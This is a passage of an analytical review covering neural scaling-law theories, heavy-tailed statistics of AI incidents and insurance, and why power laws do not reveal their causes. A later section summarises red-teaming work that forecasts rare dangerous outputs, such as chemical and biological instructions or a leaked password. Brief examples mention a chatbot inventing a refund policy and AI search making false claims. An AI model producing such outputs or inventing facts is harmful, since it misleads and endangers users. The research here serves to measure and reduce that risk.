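The size of the overlap comes from geometry. Take two random directions and choose axes so that the first direction lies along one of them. The squared overlap is then the square of the second direction's coordinate on that axis. Its w squared coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/w. Errors from overlap therefore give

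loss from limited width ∝ 1/w

and doubling the width halves this part of the loss, whatever the frequencies of the features.

Liu and colleagues tested this with small networks that had to reconstruct inputs made of 10,240 possible features. They used weight decay, a training setting that shrinks weights, to control whether the networks overlapped features or left out rare ones. When features overlapped, the exponent was close to 1 whether frequencies fell exponentially, linearly or as a power law. When the networks left out rare features, only power-law frequencies gave a power-law loss. However, if frequencies fall faster than about rank^(−1.5), the loss with overlapping features falls faster than 1/w. Token frequencies fall more slowly than that, roughly as rank^(−1).

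In four families of language models, with 100 million to 70 billion parameters, the squared overlap between token directions in the output layer fell roughly as 1/w, where w is the model's width. The fitted width exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. The overlaps are good evidence that language models store features this way, but the exponent is weaker evidence because the wider models in these families also tend to be deeper.

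### Depth and averaging

Each layer of a transformer adds an update to the numbers that represent a token. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, argue that most layers make noisy attempts at the same update, so adding layers mainly averages out errors. If each of ℓ layers contributes 1/ℓ of the update with an independent error of variance σ², the combined error has variance σ²/ℓ. Near its minimum the loss varies with the square of the error, so

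loss from limited depth ∝ 1/ℓ

One alternative is that the layers follow a smooth path in small steps. With ℓ layers, each step has an error proportional to 1/ℓ², and ℓ independent errors add up to about ℓ^(−3/2). Squaring gives a loss proportional to 1/ℓ³, so doubling the depth would cut this part of the loss to an eighth instead of a half. Another is that each layer builds more abstract concepts from those in the previous layer, in which case simple inputs should need fewer layers than complex ones.

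In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the middle layers updated 99.6% of tokens by similar amounts, which is evidence against the idea that successive layers build more abstract representations. Successive updates were also nearly uncorrelated, so the layers are unlikely to be following a smooth path. A fit to about 200 of Hoffmann's runs gave a depth exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3, which rules out an exponent of 3 but is too imprecise to establish an exponent of 1. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

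They also did not explain why layers would behave so similarly. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces this similarity to attention, the operation that sets how much weight a transformer gives each earlier token. Attention normally uses softmax, a function that turns scores into positive shares adding up to 1. The paper compares softmax attention with linear attention, which uses the raw scores.

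When the task was to find a matching example and copy its label, the loss under linear attention fell with depth ℓ at a rate that depended on the data's spectrum, while a single softmax layer solved the task. When the task was to average the labels of the two closest examples, the loss under softmax attention fell roughly as 1/ℓ for every spectrum tested, while linear attention stopped improving after one or two layers. So neither task produced power laws for both kinds of attention. The main version of the softmax network is designed to average its layers' predictions, which makes 1/ℓ much easier to obtain, but more realistic versions showed similar signs.

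### Training time and peaked predictions

A language model's output layer also uses softmax, this time to turn a score yᵢ for each possible token into a probability:

pᵢ = e^(yᵢ) / Σ e^(yⱼ)

To give nearly all the probability to one token, the model must score it far above the others. Training must therefore widen the gaps between scores, and *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the gaps widen more and more slowly as training continues.

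The simplest derivation follows an argument in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law As Attention Tries To Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, 2026). Suppose the model already ranks the tokens correctly and only the overall scale of its scores, s, still has to grow. Let g be the gap between the top two scores when s = 1. If the top token is almost certain to come next, the loss is about ln(1 + e^(−sg)), which is negligible unless g is less than roughly 1/s. If gaps near zero are as common as slightly larger ones, the share of inputs with a gap this small is proportional to 1/s, and so is the average loss.

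Gradient descent increases s at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which is proportional to 1/s². Hence

ds/dt ∝ 1/s²

s³ ∝ t

loss from limited training ∝ 1/s ∝ t^(−1/3)

Here t is the sum of the learning rates over all training steps. If a model sees each token once, with a similar learning-rate schedule and batch size at every scale, t is proportional to D, so the data exponent is also one third. Halving this part of the loss takes eight times as much training.

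The law holds only while s is large but still well below the scale that would match the true probabilities. When the true probabilities were fairly even, a small test network's loss fell almost exponentially.

The exponent also depends on the near-ties. A random walk has none, because all neighbours of a node are equally likely to come next and all other nodes are impossible. With this clear gap, the loss falls roughly as e^(−s), and the same derivation gives 1/t instead of t^(−1/3). This may partly explain why the data exponent for random walks was 0.75. It also means that some properties of the data can change the exponent even under the softmax argument.

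### The extension to attention

Pythia's developers published checkpoints from many points in each model's training. Liu and colleagues fitted the loss of these checkpoints as a power of t plus a constant, and the exponents were close to one third. After they subtracted the constants, the curves for different model sizes coincided. But the scale of the output scores stopped growing partway through training while the loss kept falling at the same rate, so growth in the scores can't explain the later fall.

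The September 2026 paper on attention offers an explanation. In small networks, any softmax that had to learn to concentrate its shares on a few options produced the one-third law, regardless of its position in the network. Attention has to do this whenever only a few earlier tokens matter. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the scores in some attention heads (separate attention units within a layer) were still growing roughly as t^(1/3) late in training.

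The team then trained a model with 160 million parameters to copy another model's raw output scores, using squared error, so that the output softmax played no part. The scale of the output scores levelled off, some attention heads kept growing, and the later part of the loss still fitted the one-third law. This is the most informative experiment in the series because it shows that the output softmax isn't the only bottleneck. To show that attention is the cause, researchers would also have to change the attention softmax and see the exponent change.

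### Deriving one third and one sixth

Liu and Gore combine the three mechanisms in a single formula:

L = E + k/t^(1/3) + u/w + v/ℓ

The constants k, u and v depend on the data and the network's design, but the exponents do not. Liu and Gore call this neural scaling universality, after phase transitions in physics, where very different materials share the same exponents.

A large transformer has about 12w²ℓ parameters. With N fixed, making the network 1% wider means making it 2% shallower. This lowers u/w by 1% and raises v/ℓ by 2%, so at the optimum

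u/w = 2v/ℓ

Width and depth should therefore grow in proportion, which makes N proportional to w³. Both terms then fall as N^(−1/3), so the parameter exponent is one third. For Hoffmann's runs, the fitted constants give a best width of about 64 times the depth, but any ratio between 20 and 180 keeps the reducible loss within 5% of its minimum.

When α and β are both one third, the compute exponent αβ/(α+β) is one sixth, so halving the reducible loss takes 64 times the compute. Parameters and tokens should grow by the same factor as compute increases.

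### How well the formula fits

Liu and Gore fixed the exponents at their theoretical values and fitted only the constants. As a check, they also let the exponents vary.

| Models | Data left out | Exponents when free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 8 models | first one or two measurements of each model; the two smallest models for width and depth | time 0.31 to 0.37 |
| Hoffmann's runs, 245 | the 10 with the fewest tokens | width 0.87 ± 0.06, depth 0.97 ± 0.20, tokens 0.34 ± 0.01 |
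| Farseer, 404 runs | the 80 with the highest loss | parameters 0.30 ± 0.01, tokens 0.349 ± 0.009 |

These values are close to the predictions, though the parameter exponent for Farseer is about three standard errors below the prediction and the width exponent for Hoffmann's runs is about two below. For Pythia, the fit of width and depth estimates three constants from six models, so it is a weak test of the predictions.

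Leaving out some runs is reasonable because the formula should hold only for large, well-trained models, but how Liu and Gore chose the number to drop is more questionable. For Hoffmann's runs and Farseer, they dropped the number that minimised the standard errors of the fitted constants. Standard errors shrink when a formula fits well, so this rule favours runs that agree with the assumed exponents, and the check with free exponents used the same runs.

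The choice affects the fitted values. The earlier fit to about 200 of Hoffmann's runs gave a token exponent of 0.30 ± 0.01 instead of 0.34 ± 0.01. For Farseer, Liu and Gore estimate a floor of 1.54, while Videau and colleagues obtained a floor of 0.45 and lower exponents.

The two-layer networks of Barkeshli and colleagues don't fit the width law well either. Their experiment on real text with a parameter exponent of 0.35 used widths from 64 to 2,048. Token representations held most of the parameters in all but the widest networks, so that exponent corresponds to a loss that falls roughly as w^(−0.4), much more slowly than 1/w. The formula may not apply to such shallow networks, but then it needs a clearer statement of where it starts to apply.

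### The two families of theory compared

The data exponent gives the most direct comparison of the theories. Cagnetta and colleagues use the statistics of the text to predict an exponent of 0.14 for WikiText and 0.185 for TinyStories. Liu and Gore predict one third for any ordinary text, and fits to Hoffmann's runs give 0.28 to 0.37.

Hoffmann's runs seem to favour an exponent of one third, but they can't be compared fairly with the figures from Cagnetta and colleagues, because only the latter include the loss floor. The paper on attention criticises those figures on this point. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues and unlimited parameters, the reducible loss, which excludes the floor, falls with an exponent of 0.37, but the slope of the total loss is 0.21 at 100 million tokens and 0.13 at 1 billion. An exponent measured on the total loss could therefore lie between 0.14 and 0.19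 even if the reducible loss fell much faster. Since the texts also differ, the two sets of numbers don't contradict each other.

Liu and Gore suggest that each theory is right at a different stage of training. Early on, a model's predictions are spread over many tokens, softmax is almost linear, and the exponent depends on the data. Later, the predictions become peaked and the one-third law applies. To support this, they report that language models follow the shallower slope early in training.

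This order is hard to explain if the two effects add up. When tokens increase a thousandfold, a term with an exponent of 0.16 falls by a factor of 3, and one with an exponent of one third falls by a factor of 10. The slower-falling term makes up a growing share of the loss, so the curve should become shallower with scale. For the curve to get steeper, the limit set by the data would have to stop mattering, and Liu and Gore leave open what determines when that happens.

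The theories also differ on why more text helps. Cagnetta and colleagues argue that it reveals correlations previously hidden by chance variation. In Liu and Gore's account, once a data set is large and varied enough, more text helps mainly by adding training steps, which repeating old text could also do.

### Experiments that would separate them

The table sets out what each view implies for several changes to the data or the network.

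| Change | If the data set the exponents | If Liu and Gore's mechanisms set them |
|---|---|---|
| Use texts whose correlations fade at different rates but whose next tokens are equally predictable | the data exponent changes by a calculable amount | the data exponent stays at one third and only the constant changes |
| Train for longer on the same large text | the loss levels off once the model has used the correlations that the text reveals | the loss keeps falling as t^(−1/3), at least until the model starts to memorise |
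| Remove softmax from both attention and the output | the exponents stay about the same | the one-third law disappears |
| Use weight decay to prevent features from overlapping | the width exponent stays about the same | the width exponent moves from 1 to a value set by feature frequencies |

The second test needs care, because memorisation can raise the loss on new text and hide any further progress. The third test would probably make the model much worse, so researchers would have to compare exponents rather than losses.

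The experiments of Barkeshli and colleagues come closest to the first test, and they pose problems for both views. With the same kind of network, the data exponent fell from 0.55 for token pairs to 0.41 for real text, which contradicts a fixed exponent. But the next token also became more predictable, as the estimated loss floor fell from 5.40 to 3.18 nats, so the change might reflect how peaked the predictions were rather than how the text was correlated. Changing the training set-up also lowered the parameter exponent for the same web text from 0.50 to 0.35, which the data alone can't explain.

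## The sizes of AI incidents, losses and other harmful events

The sizes of AI harms, unlike scaling laws, form a distribution. The tail of that distribution determines whether most of the damage comes from many ordinary incidents or a few enormous ones. Estimating the tail requires a list of events with measured sizes, which existing databases of AI incidents don't provide.

### What the databases record

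The AI Incident Database collects reports from experts and the public about harm involving AI. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify these reports and rate their severity. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the tracker's data as of 10 June 2026, which covered 1,498 incidents. Each incident has ratings from 0 to 5 for ten kinds of harm, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm of each kind.

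The ratings rank incidents, but the steps between them have no fixed size. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and only 10 are rated 5. If the other 322 are all rated 2 to 4, then 332 incidents are rated 2 or higher, about 33 times as many as are rated 5, three steps up. The tail exponent a is then 0.51 if each step means a tenfold larger loss, 1.06 if it means a threefold larger loss, and 1.68 if it means a doubling. The ratings are therefore compatible with either an infinite or a finite mean loss.

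Selective reporting also distorts the tail. MIT warns that some sampling bias is inevitable because reporting is voluntary, and people presumably report large incidents more often than small ones. If the chance of a report grows as size to the power r, a true exponent of a is recorded as a − r. For example, if a tenfold larger incident is twice as likely to be reported, r is about 0.3, and a true exponent of 1.5 is recorded as 1.2.

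It isn't always clear what counts as one incident, or as an AI incident at all. In the OECD's separate incident monitor, *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) combines several thefts totalling over $600 million in one entry. *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) covers a theft in which AI's only reported role was failing to notice a flaw. *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions* (2026) describes a product launch that might cause harm in future.

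To avoid giving the ratings numerical sizes, Giudici and colleagues used Lorenz zonoids, which extend the Lorenz curve for measuring inequality to several quantities. For each kind of harm, they counted the incidents at each level from 1 to 5 and calculated an index of how uneven the counts were. Environmental harm had the highest index, 0.461, and malicious content the lowest, 0.359.

But Giudici and colleagues' formula gives 0.462 when every incident has the same rating, and environmental harm had the lowest ratings of the ten kinds. Its high index mostly means that nearly all incidents did little environmental harm. They warn that a high index alone doesn't indicate greater severity, though they also suggest that categories with a high index may deserve closer attention. The index can't show whether a few events cause most of the harm, which is what matters for a heavy tail.

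### The Binance theft

Even if every loss had a value in dollars, the tail would depend on which losses count as AI incidents. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Yaffe-Bellany and Volz report in *Binance's $6.3 bn hack signals the start of a risky era* that the previous record for a cryptocurrency theft was $1.5 billion.

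The next day, The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) reported no evidence that the hackers had used AI. Evidence came on 3 November in Binance's initial findings, which The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) describes. In June, a tampered installer exposed information about an engineer and his colleagues. In September, the hackers gave another employee a fake job interview and a coding assignment that infected his work computer. On 20 October, they used that computer and one of Binance's own AI tools to take control of two more engineers' devices. Nine days later, they ran the script that launched the theft.

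Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, called the use of the internal tool a new aspect of the attack, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*. He added that other steps, such as the fake interview and the malicious file, did not need a language model. The FBI blames North Korea, which denies involvement. Joshua Saxe, another security executive, told Yaffe-Bellany and Volz that North Korea had hackers who could have done this before AI. So AI was part of the attack, but nobody has shown that the theft would have failed without it.

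Including the theft could change the whole estimate. Suppose a database holds 50 AI-related losses above $1 million, with a total of $300 million and a fitted exponent a of 1.2. Adding the theft lowers a to 1.01 and raises the average loss from $6 million to $129 million. Binance says it froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion. Excluding that amount gives almost the same exponent, 1.02, but lowers the average to $74 million.

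The size of the theft also does not show that AI has changed the risk. The theft was 4.2 times the old record, but if a is 1.2, about 18% of losses above the old record should be at least that large.

### Data breaches, wars and terrorism

Other fields have better measurements, though researchers still disagree about the tails. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) found a = 0.7 for the number of personal records lost in a data breach, which implies an infinite mean. *Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) found that a lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean, described the sizes of American breaches over a decade, and that they had not grown over time.

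In a third analysis, *The extreme risk of personal data breaches and the erosion of privacy*, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2016) added a cutoff. They estimated a maximum breach of about 200 million records and expected it to grow by half in five years. Yahoo soon disclosed a breach from 2013 that turned out to affect all 3 billion of its accounts. The largest recorded event is a poor guide to the largest possible event, especially when victims take years to discover or disclose their losses.

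The exponent for the cost of breaches can differ from the exponent for the number of records. If the cost of a breach grew as the number of records to the power 0.7, an a of 0.7 for records would become an a of 1 for costs.

For wars, the estimate of a depends on the method as well as the data. Clauset and colleagues estimated 0.7 and Newman estimated 0.80 for wars from 1816 to 1980, while Roberts and Turcotte got about 0.4 from the same list by measuring slopes on a plot. *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) used 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found a = 0.53 above about 7,000 battle deaths. It also found that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically significant evidence of a change.

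Cirillo and Taleb (2016), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 2,000 years of conflict and reached a similar conclusion about peace. Their method takes account of the fact that a war can't kill more people than are alive. They transform the number of deaths y into

H·ln(1/(1 − y/H))

where H is the world's population (leaving out a small correction for the minimum size). With H at 8 billion, 80 million deaths become 80.4 million, but 4 billion become 5.5 billion, and the scale has no upper limit. They fit a heavy tail on this scale and convert it back, which gives a finite mean well above the average of the recorded wars.

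The mean depends heavily on the limit. With Clauset's exponent and a sharp cutoff at 8 billion deaths, wars that kill more than 7,000 people would have a mean death toll of about 5.5 million and a median of about 26,000. Lowering the cutoff to 800 million would reduce the mean to 1.9 million, although no war on record comes close to either cutoff.

Terrorist attacks have a lighter tail, with an exponent *a* of about 1.4. The exponent varied between about 0.75 and 1.75 when Clauset, Young and Gleditsch fitted it separately for different periods. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly six times as many people as the next-largest attack in the data. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) puts the chance of at least one attack that large since 1968 at 11 to 35%, depending on the model of the tail.

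These comparisons are a reason to take heavy tails seriously for AI, particularly when AI causes harm in the same way, as in cybercrime. But they can't establish the exponent for AI, because exponents vary between fields, periods and units of measurement.

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes borrowing a distribution from a similar process until enough AI data exist. To allow for new kinds of failure, the model draws a small share of events from a heavy-tailed distribution. Experts choose that share and how heavy the tail is, so the estimate of extreme losses depends largely on their judgement. Correcting the estimate with data would take a long time. For example, if one event in 1,000 comes from the heavy-tailed distribution, there is a 61% chance that the first 500 events include none.

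### Cascades near a critical point

Large harms can come from cascades, in which each failure can trigger others. Let R be the average number of further failures that each one triggers. Cascades die out if R is below the critical point, R = 1. Above it, some keep growing until they run out of things to affect.

At the critical point, the chance that a cascade lasts more than t steps falls as 1/t, as Muñoz (2018), in *Colloquium*, explains. The average number of active failures per cascade stays at 1, so the few cascades that last t steps must have about t active failures each. Their total size is therefore about t². A cascade larger than s has to last about √s steps, so

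P(S > s) ∝ s^(−1/2)

and a = 1/2. Below the critical point, the power law has a cutoff at a size of roughly 2/(1−R)². The table assumes that the number of failures each one triggers follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent random events.

| R | Average cascade size | Chance of more than 100 failures | Chance of more than 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.7% | about 1 in 100,000 |
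| 0.99 | 100 | 7.1% | 1.7% |
| 1 | infinite | 8.0% | 2.5% |

Reducing R from 1 to 0.9 makes cascades of more than 1,000 failures about 2,500 times rarer. Measures that slightly reduce the spread of failures could therefore prevent most very large cascades, while small ones would remain almost as common.

A long power law requires R to be very close to 1, which would be a coincidence unless something keeps it there. In 1987 Per Bak and colleagues proposed self-organised criticality, in which the system's own dynamics keep it near the critical point. In their sandpile model, grains fall slowly onto a grid, and a site with too many grains passes some to its neighbours, which may then topple too. Grains build up while avalanches are small and fall off the edge when avalanches are large, which keeps the pile near the critical point. Muñoz notes that a system settles exactly at the critical point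 only if grains arrive infinitely slowly compared with avalanches and none disappear inside the grid. Otherwise it fluctuates around that point.

Highly optimised tolerance explains large failures without a critical point. Cascades are plausible where many AI agents act on one another's output, but nobody appears to have measured R for such a system.

### Crossing a threshold

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) considers harm from a sudden change within one system. A control parameter, such as the strength of attacks on a model, varies at random. If it exceeds a critical value, the system jumps to a different state, and the loss depends on z, the distance past that value. Otherwise there is no loss.

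The distribution of losses depends on how loss varies with z. Suppose first that the loss is z^(−q), which is largest just past the threshold. The loss exceeds y when z is less than y^(−1/q). If the parameter is about equally likely to land anywhere near the threshold, the probability of a loss above y is proportional to y^(−1/q), a power law with a = 1/q. With q = 2 and z uniform between 0 and 1, 10% of crossings cause a loss above 100 and 1% cause a loss above 10,000.

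Now suppose the loss is z^q, so it grows with distance. The tail of the losses then depends on the tail of the parameter's distribution, and it follows a power law only if the parameter's tail already does. For example, if q = 2 and z is the absolute value of a standard normal variable, the chance of a loss above 100 is about 1 in 10^23.

Perrier's proof mixes the two cases. It assumes that z shrinks to zero as the loss grows, as in the first case, but derives a formula in which z grows with the loss, as in the second. The paper's main example, the fold, is a standard model of sudden change and belongs to the second case. Crossing a threshold can therefore produce a heavy tail, but doesn't always. Perrier acknowledges that what the control parameter would be in a real AI system is an open question.

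### How fast records grow

The tail exponent a matters most for forecasting the largest of n events, whose size grows roughly as n^(1/a) under a power law. The table shows this growth, taking the expected maximum as the size that one event in n exceeds.

| Distribution | Growth of the record from 100 to 10,000 events | Growth from 10,000 to 1 million events |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, a = 0.7 | 720 times | 720 times |
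| Power law, a = 1.2 | 46 times | 46 times |
| Power law, a = 2 | 10 times | 10 times |
| Lognormal, standard deviation of the logarithm 2 | 16 times | 8 times |
| Exponential | 2 times | 1.5 times |

At first, the lognormal's record grows by an amount between those for the power laws with a = 1.2 and a = 2, but the next hundredfold increase in events raises it much less. A forecaster with 100 events could easily mistake a lognormal for a power law, or the reverse.

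Small samples also leave a wide margin of error. With 50 events in the tail and a fitted a of 1.2, the standard error is 0.17, so values of a within one standard error give anything from 29 to 87 instead of 46. Even if a is exactly 1.2, the record varies by chance, and the top of its 90% range is about 30 times the bottom.

The calculation also assumes that new events come from the same distribution as old ones and that there is no cutoff below the forecast record. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI, whose abilities and uses change quickly.

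### What heavy tails mean for insurance

Insurers have to price this uncertainty. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found that an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of use grew about 4.5-fold a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years. They consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions.

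It also reports signs that the worst losses are growing. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025, a solar company sued Google over false claims in Google's AI search feature, which had cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. But the largest loss on record tends to rise with the number of incidents, even if the tail stays the same. With a = 1.2, a fourfold increase in incidents should multiply it by about 3.2. The jump between these two cases is much larger, but they are selected examples, so they can't show whether the tail has become heavier.

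Insurance pools many risks to make the average loss predictable. If the variance is finite, a hundred times as many independent policies make the average ten times more predictable. If a is between 1 and 2, the random variation in total losses is about the size of the largest loss, which grows as n^(1/a), while premiums grow in proportion to n. The relative uncertainty therefore falls only as n^(1/a − 1). With a = 1.2, a hundred times as many policies reduce it by a factor of just 2.2. Pooling independent losses fails completely only if a is below 1, because the largest loss then grows faster than total premiums.

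AI losses may not be independent. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could affect thousands of policyholders at once. Insuring more customers of the same model would do little to spread that risk.

Insurers can limit what they pay per claim, which makes the average payout finite for any a. With a limit 1,000 times the smallest covered loss, the average payout is 2 times that loss if a is 2, 4.7 times if a is 1.2, and 24 times if a is 0.7. Someone else has to bear the part of any loss above the limit. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none for larger ones, which would need industry-wide funds, catastrophe bonds or government support.

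They also argue that past claims will always lag behind a technology that changes this fast, so they propose basing prices partly on tests of the systems themselves.

### Forecasting rare behaviours from small tests

A test of a few thousand questions will probably miss a failure that happens once in a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore measure how close each question comes to causing a failure. For each question, they estimate the probability p that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score:

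ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The method plots each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the points should lie roughly on a straight line. Extending the line gives the expected highest score among many more questions. A straight line implies that −ln p for the worst question falls as a power of the number of questions.

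For example, suppose the worst of 100 questions has a p of 0.01% and the worst of 1,000 has a p of 0.1%. Then −ln p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of questions, p is 0.56% for the worst of 10,000 questions and 2.1% for the worst of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

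*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses extreme value theory to forecast the worst unseen question. Its test was less demanding, because it forecast only 2.3 times as many questions as it measured.

Both methods rely on test questions that resemble real use. If one prompt in 100 million causes a failure, a test of a million prompts will probably produce no failures, while ten billion real prompts will produce about a hundred. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) showed in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast can be far too low when the test lacks a rare, risky kind of input. It can also be too low when the tail of the scores is heavier than exponential. For all eleven models they tried on real prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word.

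Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They repeatedly split a set of inputs into a small test set and a large set that stands in for real use, then train the model to reduce the error of the forecast. To stop the model from becoming riskier, the training uses only changes that would lower an input's risk score. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this method cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training for safety directly did. But the training set has to include the rare kinds of input, so the forecast could still be too low if real use includes a kind that nobody anticipated.

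These methods forecast how likely a behaviour is, but not how much harm results, which depends on what happens next. A model that gives one person dangerous instructions might cause no harm or a disaster. Estimating losses would require combining these probabilities with a distribution of consequences, for which there are still no adequate AI data.

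## Why a power law does not identify its cause, and what evidence does

Better records of AI incidents could establish the tail exponent of the resulting losses without showing whether cascades, thresholds or something else produced the tail. The same uncertainty applies to any power law that more than one process can produce.

### Why the odds stay the same

Bayes' rule gives the effect of data on two competing explanations:

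odds after the data = odds before the data × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under one explanation divided by their probability under the other. If both explanations predict the same distribution, the ratio is 1 for every sample, so the data don't change the odds between the explanations.

For example, suppose species and genera multiply at the same rate in Yule's process. In the exact solution, the share of genera with more than x species is 1/(x+1), so a = 1. A process without preferential attachment can produce the same distribution. Suppose each item starts at size 1 and has a fixed probability p of stopping before each further gain of 1, with p spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items. The share of items larger than x is the average of (1−p)^x, which is also 1/(x+1). So a researcher who initially thinks Yule's process is three times as likely as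 the other should still think so after measuring a million sizes.

Knowing the items' ages would change the odds between the two processes. In Yule's process, 89% of the items larger than 20 belong to the oldest tenth. In the other process, only 10% do if items finish growing quickly. If three randomly chosen items larger than 20 all belong to the oldest tenth, the odds in favor of Yule's process rise from 3:1 to about 2,100:1. If none of them does, the odds become about 185:1 against it.

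The exponent is evidence when one explanation fixes its value in advance. Suppose one theory requires a = 2, while another allows any value from 0.5 to 3.5 with equal probability. A measurement of 2.0 with a standard error of 0.1 favours the stricter theory by 12 to 1, and a measurement of 1.5 with the same error favours the looser one by about 22,000 to 1. Barabási and Albert's basic model fixes a in this way, but a version with an adjustable head start can match any a above 1.

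### Why so many processes produce the same shape

Many of the processes share the same algebra, as Simkin and Roychowdhury show. Suppose each step divides the share of items that get that far by u and multiplies their size by v. Then

a = ln u / ln v

The table applies this formula to three examples from earlier sections and to cosmic rays. In 1949 the physicist Enrico Fermi proposed that cosmic-ray particles gain a small percentage of energy each time they bounce off a moving magnetic field, until a nuclear collision stops them. The cosmic-ray row assumes a gain of 1% per bounce and an average of 60 bounces.

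| Process | One step | Share divided by | Size multiplied by | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yule's genera | a million years of age | 1.41 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Champernowne's incomes | one income class up | 1.33 | 1.25 | 1.29 |
| Miller's random typing | one letter fewer | 26 | 31.7 | 0.94 |
| Fermi's cosmic rays | one bounce | 1.017 | 1.01 | 1.7 |

With suitable rates, a can take any positive value. Even if we know the mechanism, we can infer only the ratio of the two rates from a. For example, a is 0.5 if the number of genera doubles every two million years and the number of species doubles every million, but it is also 0.5 if both take a hundred times as long.

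Other processes produce the same exponents. If a gambler wins or loses a dollar on each toss of a fair coin, the chance of not having returned to the starting amount after t tosses falls as t^(−1/2). Muñoz gives this result for unbiased random walks in one dimension. The sizes of critical cascades also have a = 1/2, so that exponent alone isn't evidence of a critical point. Roman and Bertolotti list about a dozen mechanisms and add one of their own, in which the exponent is again adjustable.

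Many ways of combining data also preserve power laws. Sornette notes that sums, products and maxima of quantities with power-law tails usually have power-law tails too. If half of all incidents come from a process with a = 1.2 and half from one with a = 2, both with the same minimum, about 98% of incidents above 100 times that minimum come from the first process. The tail of the combined data would look like a single power law with a close to 1.2.

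### Simon against Mandelbrot

The first long dispute of this kind was about word frequencies. Mandelbrot published an explanation based on efficiency in 1953. Simon (1955), in *On a class of skew distribution functions*, proposed that writers tend to repeat words in proportion to their earlier use. He noted similar distributions in word frequencies, publications per scientist, city populations, incomes and species per genus, and conjectured that the only thing such different phenomena could share was the structure of their underlying probability mechanisms.

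Mandelbrot and Simon exchanged six papers in *Information and Control* between 1959 and 1961, and Mitzenmacher quotes the exchange at length. Mandelbrot called Simon's model circular when applied to words and genera, and Simon replied that the objections were unfounded. In a "Final Note", Mandelbrot then called the model "totally inadequate" to derive the desired results. Simon replied again, Mandelbrot added a postscript, and Simon's last reply called the new objections invalid too. *Mechanisms for Generating Power-Law Size Distributions, Part 4* (Dodds, 2024) quotes Mandelbrot's complaint that most of Simon's 1960 reply was irrelevant.

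The frequency data could not settle the argument because both models could match them. The careful estimate of a for *Moby Dick* is 0.95. Simon's model can give exactly that value if new words become rarer as the text gets longer, and random typing, which is equivalent to Mandelbrot's model, gives 0.94.

Both explanations also assume something close to what they set out to explain. Simon's version for a below 1 assumes that the rate of new words already follows a power law. Mandelbrot's derivation assumes that the cost of a word rises with the logarithm of its rank, and that logarithm turns an exponential into a power law.

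The order in which words appear is of limited help in distinguishing Simon's model from one in which words have fixed frequencies and come in random order. In Simon's model with p = 0.1, a word that occurs 500 times in a text of 100,000 words would first appear around position 100. With fixed frequencies, a word that common would first appear around position 200 on average. Chance could easily hide this difference for any one word.

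Word length is better evidence, because Mandelbrot's explanation requires common words to take little effort to produce, while Simon's does not involve length. But random typing also makes short words common, so finding that common words are short would not show that anyone had optimised the language.

Mitzenmacher reports that economists have tended to side with Simon. Altmann argues that controversies over statistical laws persist mainly because methods of analysis, models and interpretations don't match, rather than because of new data. He adds that models in which a law is trivial often compete with models in which it reveals something important about the system. Random typing is one of the trivial models.

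### Internet routers with the same number of links

In *A First-Principles Approach to Understanding the Internet’s Router-level Topology*, Li, Alderson and colleagues (2004) showed how much a distribution can leave out by studying routers, the devices that forward internet traffic. A router can process only a limited amount of traffic, so it can have a few fast connections or many slow ones. One high-end model from 2002 could run 15 connections at full speed or up to 120 at a lower total speed.

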